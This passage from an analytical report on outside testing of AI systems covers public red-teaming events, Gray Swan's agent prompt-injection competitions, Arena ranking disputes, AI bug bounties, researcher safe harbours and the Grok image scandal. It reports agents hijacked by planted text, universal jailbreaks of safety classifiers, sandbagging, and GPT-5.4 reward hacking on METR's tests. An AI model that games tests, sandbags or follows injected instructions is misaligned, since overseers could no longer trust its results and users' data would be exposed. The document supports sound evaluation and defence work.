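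NIST also combined annotations and questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The table gives NIST's example scores, which are comparable only within a row because each row covers a different application and task.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
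| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red teaming gave the highest risk score only for the travel adviser. The television guide's risk score was higher in ordinary use, and the meal planner's was far higher on fixed prompts. There were only eight fixed prompts, so the meal planner's result may depend heavily on how NIST chose them. Even so, the scores do not support the idea that a crowd trying to break a system will always produce the most worrying result.

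ARIA is not a certification scheme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

Humane Intelligence picked the testers for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the online one. The second exercise took place on 24–26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, with a US government partner that the organisers did not name. Four model owners had applied to submit office software built on generative AI. Two teams attacked the software under six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's published list of such risks was a useful guide for red teaming. Selecting high scorers made the testers more skilled but less like the general public, whom the online exercise had tried to recruit.

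On 5 November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had experts in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries test four language models for harmful stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. The method relied on the participants' local knowledge, because a tester from Vietnam, for example, may recognise an insult that an English-speaking team would miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Redteaming Challenge* reports over 1,000 successful prompts in English and regional languages, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts. An online round followed in December, and Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) puts total participation above 350.

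IMDA published its evaluation report in February 2025 to urge developers to fix their models, according to a newspaper article on Magzter. Kennedy and colleagues say that the data was also useful for building benchmarks. IMDA has since repeated the challenge on a different subject. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries testing whether AI applications leak data.

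Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises can produce meaningful results and that other countries could adopt the approach. Several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, which organised the three events, and the paper gives no success rates for any event. Its evidence that people will take part is therefore much stronger than its evidence about what participants found.

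### Competitions on AI agents

Gray Swan's two agent competitions offer much fuller results. Both had the support of AISI and several developers.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
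| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The later competition used newer models and different scenarios, and attackers usually had to conceal the harm as well as cause it. The similar success rates therefore don't show that agents failed to improve between the two events.

Success rates also depend on whether organisers divide by attempts, user sessions or submissions. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% for spring 2025, far above the 3.4% in the table, because they divide by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. In the later competition, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. Dividing the successes by submissions gives about 12.8%, four times the rate per attempt. Both rates are correct, but a headline that omits the denominator can mislead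 readers about how vulnerable the agents are.

In spring 2025, players made every model violate its rules in every type of scenario, though Anthropic's Claude models resisted best overall. In the later event, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts (about one in 200) against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gap between those two models is large, but some of it may come from how the test was run. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with its reasoning on and Claude Opus 4.5 with its reasoning off. Participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. However, Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and that success rates showed no clear relation to the number of participants. This makes it less likely that one model looked weak just because more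 people attacked it.

In both competitions, a model's general capability was at most weakly linked to its resistance to attack. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will resist attacks better just because it is more capable.

Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. Most of the models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 queries. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, so these rates can't be compared with those from the competition. Zou and colleagues planned to release the test cases but keep the leaderboard private, partly so that developers wouldn't tune their models to known attacks.

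A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date, so Gray Swan now repeats the prompt-injection competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, for attacks on agents in their production software. The bounty should answer one objection to the earlier rounds, that they used simulated settings.

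### Public previews and Arena

In a public preview, people use an early version of the system for whatever they choose. The developer learns from what they do with it, what they complain about and how they rate the answers. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But early users tend to be enthusiasts, and they may not report a failure if they don't recognise it. For example, they may give a good rating to a confident false answer.

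Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects such ratings in a more controlled way. A user enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation has less effect on the user's choice.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that takes into account how strong each opponent was. On the usual scale, if models A and B have scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the probability that A wins is

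1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead means A should win about 64% of the decided votes, and an 11-point lead means about 52%.

A vote on Arena records which answer one person preferred for one prompt. It doesn't measure safety, and it can lower a model's score for behaving safely, since someone who asks for something harmful may vote against the model that refuses. The score also applies only to the version of the model that Arena was running. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that ranked highly on Arena differed from the one Meta released to the public, and Arena updated its policies in response.

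Developers also use Arena to test models before release. They submit variants under code names, watch how each performs against other models and choose one to launch. OpenAI tested GPT-5 there as "summit". Voters help shape the product without knowing whose model they are judging.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that this private testing distorts the ranking. They studied 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer that can test many variants and publish only the best has an advantage over one that submits a single model. Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this. The version later published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, still reports the 27 variants, but its abstract no longer names Meta.

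In a hypothetical example, a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-scoring variant will on average score about 20 points above its true level by luck. If the developer releases that variant and Arena keeps collecting votes, the lucky early votes make up a shrinking share of the total. When two thirds of the votes are new, about 7 points of the advantage remain.

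In its reply, Arena estimates that private testing gains a developer about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive. Arena also says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, lets any developer submit as many variants as the site has room for, and had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025.

Arena is probably right that the part of the gain that comes from luck is small and temporary. But variants usually differ, and a developer that picks the one Arena's voters like best keeps that advantage permanently, even as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. Shivalika Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will tune models to Arena's voters without making them better in general. The two sides disagree about whether Arena's voters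 want what other users want, which Arena's calculation can't settle. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's initial response avoided the main issue, which is that hiding the scores of rejected variants rewards developers for gaming the ranking and deprives the public of useful information.

The two sides also dispute who benefits from the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models account for 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues have a separate category, with another 29.7%, for models whose weights are public but which aren't fully open source. The two shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

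Singh and colleagues also found that training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 test questions. Arena objects that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment doesn't show a comparable gain with human voters. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but the data could still be useful.

Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena also planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after the release. Waiting for new votes helps correct a score that was high by luck, but the changes don't include the paper's central recommendation, that Arena permanently publish every variant's score.

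### Publicity, crowds and the duty to act

Public events bring publicity to everyone involved. DEF CON's organisers advertised their event as the largest public red-teaming exercise ever, Gray Swan (2025) called its first agent competition the largest public evaluation of its kind, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* makes a similar claim for the 2026 bounty. A company can gain credit for taking part even if it fixes nothing. Organisers can reasonably answer this concern by publishing results that could embarrass their partners. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, ranked models by name, including some from companies that had helped to design the competition, and reported that all were vulnerable.

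In an interview with ITPro Today, Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the DEF CON exercise, answered the objection that crowds are unrepresentative by arguing that public events capture more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team. This supports using crowds to find problems that a small team would overlook, but it doesn't justify treating the crowd's success rate as an estimate of what happens to the average user. NIST's field testing is better suited to estimating that. Using many testers also creates statistical problems.

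In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus on how much power participants have. Their report, for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, including the DEF CON exercise, which the Alliance had helped to host. They found that organisers usually invite the public to test systems that companies have already built, which gives people little say in what gets built or what counts as harm. They value these events as public education, but ask whether they protect the public or use it as a resource. They also call for developers to respond accountably to what participants find.

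Testing models before release only partly addresses this criticism. The spring 2025 competition included several unreleased models, and Arena's voters judge many more. The public tests these models earlier, but the organisers still choose the questions and the developer decides what to do with the answers.

DEF CON's 2024 event came closer to the accountable response that Ranjit Singh and colleagues want. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prize-winner explains that participants had to find flaws not already covered by the model card, the public document describing what the model is meant to do. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme ruled on the reports, decided what to change in the documentation and paid for reports that showed a need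 for disclosure.

The Allen Institute therefore had to respond while the testers were still present. But the panel's rulings concerned the documentation. A participant could win by proving that OLMo had an undisclosed flaw, and the institute could resolve the issue by disclosing the flaw. It did not have to fix the model.

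## Bounties and independent research

During DEF CON 2024, the Allen Institute for AI paid for reports of undisclosed flaws. In a bug bounty, a developer makes a similar offer for months or years. The developer's rules set out which flaws it will pay for (the scope), what proof a report needs, how much it pays, what testers must keep confidential and who decides whether a report qualifies. Testers usually search at their own expense and earn nothing if they find nothing, so the rules strongly influence where they look.

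### OpenAI's public bounty

OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to pay for reports of flaws that could lead to harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It runs alongside a security bounty that had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Much of the scope concerns agents. A report qualifies if an attacker can plant text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The tester must be able to reproduce the hijacking at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also pays for reports of its agents taking forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, and of other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material.

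The 50% rule saves staff from investigating attacks that worked once by chance, but it is hard to apply precisely with only a few attempts. If a tester tries an attack ten times, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least five times, while one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of working fewer than five times. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts a report needs. The attack that CAISI demonstrated on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 succeeded about half the time, which would have put it right at the threshold.

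The rule also leaves out attacks that seldom work but are easy to repeat. An attack that succeeds once in 20 tries falls far below the threshold, but an attacker who tried it on 10,000 users' agents would hijack about 500 of them.

Flaws in account enforcement are also in scope, including ways to evade a suspension or ban. Paying for reports of these flaws is sensible because they help every kind of attacker. Someone who can evade bans is in much the same position as the attacker with ten accounts in the earlier worked example, who was far more likely to succeed than an attacker with one.

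OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that open a direct path to harming users and that it can fix with specific steps. OpenAI's own bounty teams triage the reports and can transfer them between the safety and security programmes, so the company decides what counts as a flaw in its own systems.

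### Private bounties on biological misuse

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but only from people it has selected. In July 2026, it turned a bounty on GPT-5.5's biological safeguards into an ongoing private programme that also covers GPT-5.6 and later models (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. They look for universal jailbreaks, which in this programme means methods that defeat a set biosafety challenge. OpenAI raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

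The two OpenAI programmes differ mainly because of what a successful report contains. A report on a hijacked agent describes a product flaw, while a report on a biological jailbreak may contain dangerous information and a method for getting more of it, which is a good reason to vet the people who write such reports. Vetting also narrows the search, because it may exclude people who have unusual ideas but no credentials.

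Anthropic runs a similar programme through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against requests for help with biological weapons and similar threats. Anthropic gives accepted testers a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers. It then uses an internal scale to score how detailed and accurate the answers are, at its sole discretion.

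Anthropic has used a strict standard of proof from early on. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty on a prototype of these classifiers, in which a jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten forbidden questions in detail. Although the bounty was private, 183 people actively took part. The reward was up to $15,000, less than half the current maximum.

Anthropic's confidentiality terms heavily favour the company. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, or to describe the classifiers or models they tested. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish everything they submit. Keeping a working attack secret protects the public, but this reason for secrecy weakens once the attack no longer works. Outsiders must also depend on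 Anthropic to learn how many people succeeded and how hard they had to try.

### Google's programme and the security bounties

Google published criteria for rewarding reports of AI flaws in 2023. In October 2025 it moved AI products into a separate programme, partly because testers had found the old rules confusing. Two of its security managers said that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products.

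SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google bases rewards on the kind of damage and the importance of the product. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps or the AI features in Google Search, and up to $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting a leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that a bonus for report quality and novelty can raise the largest payment to $30,000. One panel considers each report under both the abuse and security rules and pays the higher reward, so testers no longer lose money by choosing the wrong category.

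Google's bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves contrary to its developer's intentions). But it covers attacks that alter a victim's data or leak it without approval, and some of these could begin with a prompt injection. Eligibility therefore seems to depend more on the harm to a victim than on the technique.

Anthropic also runs a security bounty, separate from its programme on biological jailbreaks. The policy it published in May 2026 requires testers to supply a working demonstration and enough detail for staff to reproduce it. When several people report the same vulnerability, only the first receives a reward. Jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope, but testers can report them by email.

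| Programme | Who may take part | What earns a reward | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, flaws in account enforcement | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions for direct harm |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Selected applicants | Defeating a set biosafety challenge | Universal ones, with smaller awards for partial success |
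| Anthropic model-safety bounty | Selected applicants | Detailed answers to set biological questions | Universal ones only |
| Anthropic security bounty | Public | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Excluded, with an email address for reports |
| Google AI programme | Public | Changing a victim's account, leaking data, stealing model parameters | Excluded, with reporting through the product |

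### The dispute over scope

A flaw outside a bounty's scope earns no reward, and its finder may have no clear way to report it. For example, a researcher might show that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English. Security bounties don't apply because nobody has broken into anything. The researcher hasn't used a jailbreak either, and OpenAI's exception requires specific steps to fix the problem, which a researcher without access to the training data may be unable to supply. The researcher could use the product's feedback button or write to a general address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but its policy sets no such deadline for its jailbreak address.

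Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems. It runs its bounty to get security and abuse reports directly and pay for them quickly. For content problems, Google wants reports to include the model, the context and other technical details, and it has built reporting into its products to collect them. This is a reasonable argument for a product that millions of people use, because most unwanted replies are individually minor and staff would have to decide the value of each one.

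Developers also have to control the number of reports. AI tools have made it easy to produce plausible descriptions of flaws that don't exist or don't matter. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that a surge of weak submissions led Google to tighten the criteria for its Android and Chrome bounties and reward real-world impact over volume. Anthropic reserves the right to close AI-written reports of theoretical vulnerabilities. A bounty that paid for any bad chatbot reply would be far easier to overwhelm with submissions.

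Researchers object that these rules steer outside attention towards the harms that developers already recognise. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) contrast security research, for which the US Congress encourages bounties and legal protections, with AI safety research, which had neither kind of support when they wrote. At a workshop in October 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that legal protections for software testing don't clearly cover risks such as bias, discrimination, toxicity and harmful outputs, according to the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker. These risks also don't fit easily into bounties designed for software vulnerabilities.

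The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone can define a content failure precisely enough to pay for it. The biological bounties show that developers can when the harm worries them enough. In these bounties, developers set the questions in advance, write a scoring guide and pay for methods that work across the whole list. A developer could do the same for medical errors or discrimination, using a fixed set of cases and, for discrimination, a minimum difference between groups that would count as a failure. This wouldn't work for every harm, and it would cost money. The developers' argument better justifies not paying for every bad reply than excluding whole kinds of harm.

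A developer that refuses to pay for content reports can still give researchers a way to submit them to a named team that tracks each report and replies. This would answer much of the objection and cost less than a wider bounty.

### Testing without an invitation

Some research doesn't fit any programme, and some researchers don't want to accept a developer's confidentiality terms. Researchers in either situation can test the public product like any other user, but its terms of use may restrict the behaviour they want to examine, such as repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer. Automated enforcement can then suspend their accounts before anyone at the company knows about the study.

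Klyman and colleagues argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. The amount of research this prevents is hard to estimate because studies that people are afraid to start usually go unrecorded. At the 2024 workshop, Geiger said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests that advocates had too few of them.

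A full safe harbour has a legal part, which protects the tester from lawsuits and prosecution, and a technical part, which keeps the tester's account working or restores it after an automated ban. Speakers at the workshop called for both.

Anthropic's security policy promises no legal action over research that, in the company's sole judgment, followed the policy in good faith. The promise doesn't mention account bans. It covers the disclosure of "vulnerabilities", but the policy puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope, so a researcher who studies the model's replies can't be sure the promise applies. Testers must also wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they tell anyone else about a vulnerability, though the company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

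In January, HackerOne (2026) published a broader model, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt. Those that do promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. An exemption removes the grounds for a ban, but enforcement software may still suspend the researcher's account unless staff have marked it as exempt. The announcement doesn't name any organisation that had already adopted the framework.

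The promise covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Many chatbots run on another company's model, so a researcher might be covered by a promise from the company that built the chatbot but not by one from the company that built the model.

The law offers researchers little more protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne asked the department for guidance on AI, received none, and turned to industry. Even where the policy applies, it covers only prosecution, so a company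 can still sue a researcher or close their account.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that legislators and developers create safe harbours for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established best practice. This requirement would make it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher after being caught, but it could also favour professional auditors over lone researchers. There is also little established practice to follow yet. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that he had no standard procedure for disclosing AI vulnerabilities.

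Distinguishing researchers from attackers is the hardest part of the technical half. Registration solves this. In its security bounty, Anthropic has testers open accounts with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their HackerOne name, so that staff can recognise the traffic. But registration also tells the developer in advance who is looking and perhaps what they are looking for. A developer could instead let a banned researcher appeal to someone independent of the enforcement team. This would preserve the element of surprise, but the ban would interrupt the study.

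Researcher access programmes avoid the problem by inviting researchers in. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models before release and to propose their own evaluations or controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. In its Red Teaming Network, OpenAI commissions each piece of work and chooses the people. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Early access gives researchers more choice over what they study, but OpenAI decides who gets into both programmes.

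### When the output is illegal

A promise from a developer can't protect a tester from the criminal law. This matters most for child sexual abuse material. In the UK it is illegal to make, possess or distribute such images, including those generated by AI, so a tester who exposes a serious flaw by getting an image generator to produce one may have committed a serious crime. Developers testing their own products face the same problem. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in November 2025 that the law blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce this material, or put them at significant legal risk if they tried, so they could not tell when their safeguards were failing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), he made the same point about extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

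Harmless substitutes, such as NIST's plot twists, are of limited use for testing the dedicated safeguards against child abuse images, because a test that uses a substitute may never reach those safeguards.

Parliament passed a *technology testing defence* as part of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Secretary could authorise named people or organisations to investigate whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or whether someone has adapted it for that purpose. Authorised testers would have a defence to specified offences committed during the testing. The defence would also cover tests of whether a system gives advice on grooming children.

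Each authorisation could carry conditions, and the Home Secretary could change, suspend or withdraw it. Testers might have to pay fees to cover the cost of authorisation and monitoring, and breaking the conditions could become a criminal offence punishable by a fine. Parliament would have to approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but not the individual authorisations, because the government wanted to be able to change the list of testers quickly.

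The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but this didn't authorise anyone to start testing. The defence depends on further regulations, and there appears to be no public record that Parliament has approved any, so researchers in the UK may not have any protection yet. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet on child abuse material, published in May, describes the defence as a power to permit testing. In early coverage, Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* reported that the government had approved charities and technology firms to test AI systems, when it had only proposed a way to approve them.

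The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The factsheet says the offence won't criminalise ordinary AI developers. But once it is in force, anyone who wants to study the models that offenders use will commit a crime by possessing such a model, unless a defence applies.

Authorisation would help selected organisations, probably technology firms and child-safety charities, but would do little for independent researchers. It also provides only the legal protection in a safe harbour. A developer could still suspend the account of an authorised charity that tested its public image generator, unless the developer had agreed to the test.

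### Counting Grok's images

In January 2026, outside researchers measured a major failure of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without sending it any test requests. Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users can ask the account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Because the images were public, researchers could collect and count them.

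Neither they nor the users needed to get past any safeguard. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* notes that the users' requests were mostly simple and direct. If a tester had found the same behaviour in a Google product, Google would probably have classed it as a content issue under its rules and paid nothing for it.

Three groups made separate measurements. AI Forensics, a research organisation, published first, on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the 50,000 requests and 20,000 images the group collected. On 22 January, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, released estimates of the total. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports both.

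| Who measured | Dates of the images | Images analysed | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

The Times used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and journalists then checked a selection by hand. According to an analytics company, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Applying the 41% share to this total gives about 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

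CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had posted were sexualised. The two estimates don't conflict, because CCDH covered a slightly longer period and counted men and children as well as women. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

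With a random sample of 20,000, the main figure has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could matter more than chance. If the process wrongly flagged just one in every thousand of the other images as a sexualised image of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. It could also have missed real cases, which would make the estimate too low. AI Forensics had a similar problem because it relied on Google's Gemini vision model to judge age. It found that 2% of all images, sexualised or not, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, a category that includes 18-year-olds, who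 are adults.

None of the totals measures how many people Grok undressed without their consent. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH cautioned it hadn't examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented. Someone already wearing a bikini in the original would count the same as someone Grok had undressed. The figures are also shares of the images Grok posted, so they don't measure how often it refused a request. And they leave out everything users made privately on Grok's website and app.

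The method worked because Grok's output was published. Nobody could measure ChatGPT this way, since its conversations are private. Collecting public posts also carries legal risks. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X to study hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but his appeal was still pending in January 2026. Researchers who save images from such posts may also end up possessing illegal ones.

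On 8 January, X limited image generation on the social network to paying users. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's account there to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Both changes came before the Times and CCDH published their totals, so those estimates can't have prompted the changes. AI Forensics' first report could have contributed, but victims had already protested publicly and several governments had opened investigations.

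AI Forensics repeated the measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). This suggests that X had added safeguards, though part of the fall may have come from the restriction on who could make requests. Paying users made 22% of the images before the restriction and almost all of them afterwards. AI Forensics also tested Grok's website and app directly and found that they could still produce images far more explicit than those on X.

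Months later, journalists found sexualised deepfakes of well-known women still hosted on Grok's website. The images and videos disappeared after the journalists asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In April, X's safety team had said it prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes without consent.

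## Evaluators under contract and inside the company

Researchers could count Grok's images because X had published them. But most evidence about how a developer handles risk never becomes public, including unreleased models, training records and what employees tell each other. Outsiders can study it only if the developer gives them access, usually under a contract.

### OpenAI's three kinds of outside assessment

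OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company commissions from outside organisations and specialists.

In an *independent evaluation*, an outside organisation uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability or risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged evaluations of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive or undermine its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory work and cyberattacks. Evaluators received early checkpoints and some of OpenAI's results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it can reveal *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

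In a *methodology review*, outsiders check the developer's methods and evidence instead of running their own tests. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it planned to release. It wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune them to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity on its risk scale. Few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them and spent several weeks showing reviewers the results and collecting recommendations. It changed the fine-tuning process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, so readers can judge its reasons.

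METR did similar work for another company when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published a review and then an updated version, in which it anticipated how Anthropic would revise the public report. METR promised a further review if the revised report contained anything that changed its opinion.

In *subject-matter expert probing*, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, panel members devised biological scenarios, tried a helpful-only model on them, and scored how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. Experts can notice when an answer leaves out a step that matters in practice, which a fixed set of questions may not test for. However, their scores for novices are estimates, because no novice attempted the tasks.

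### Confidentiality, approval and payment

OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, they may use their results for non-commercial research or teaching if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its evaluators, either in fees or in free use of its models. Some decline the payment, which never depends on the result.

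The contracts define confidential information very broadly. It includes the terms of the agreement and everything an evaluator produces using a model, or a version of a model, that isn't public on the proposed publication date. If an evaluator finds dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint and OpenAI then abandons the model, the evaluator can't publish the finding without OpenAI's permission. The public may therefore hear especially little about the models that worried testers most. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

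OpenAI does give permission to publish, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that came out after it reviewed them. But readers can't tell from the published reports what OpenAI removed or which other reports it blocked.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose

In May 2026 OpenAI turned to the content of evaluators' reports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that they disclose the following, subject to security and confidentiality:

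- the claim, meaning whether the test estimates the most a model can do, measures a safeguard or compares systems;
- enough about the tasks for readers to understand what they test;
- the system tested, including its tools, safeguards and *harness* (the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and retry failed steps);
- the budget of attempts, computing, time and money;
- how the evaluators tried to bring out the model's best performance;
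- how they checked for anything that could make the result misleading.

The playbook includes cases where omitting one of these details would have misled readers. In one, AISI raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

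METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows the opposite error. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by *reward hacking*, or exploiting a shortcut in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

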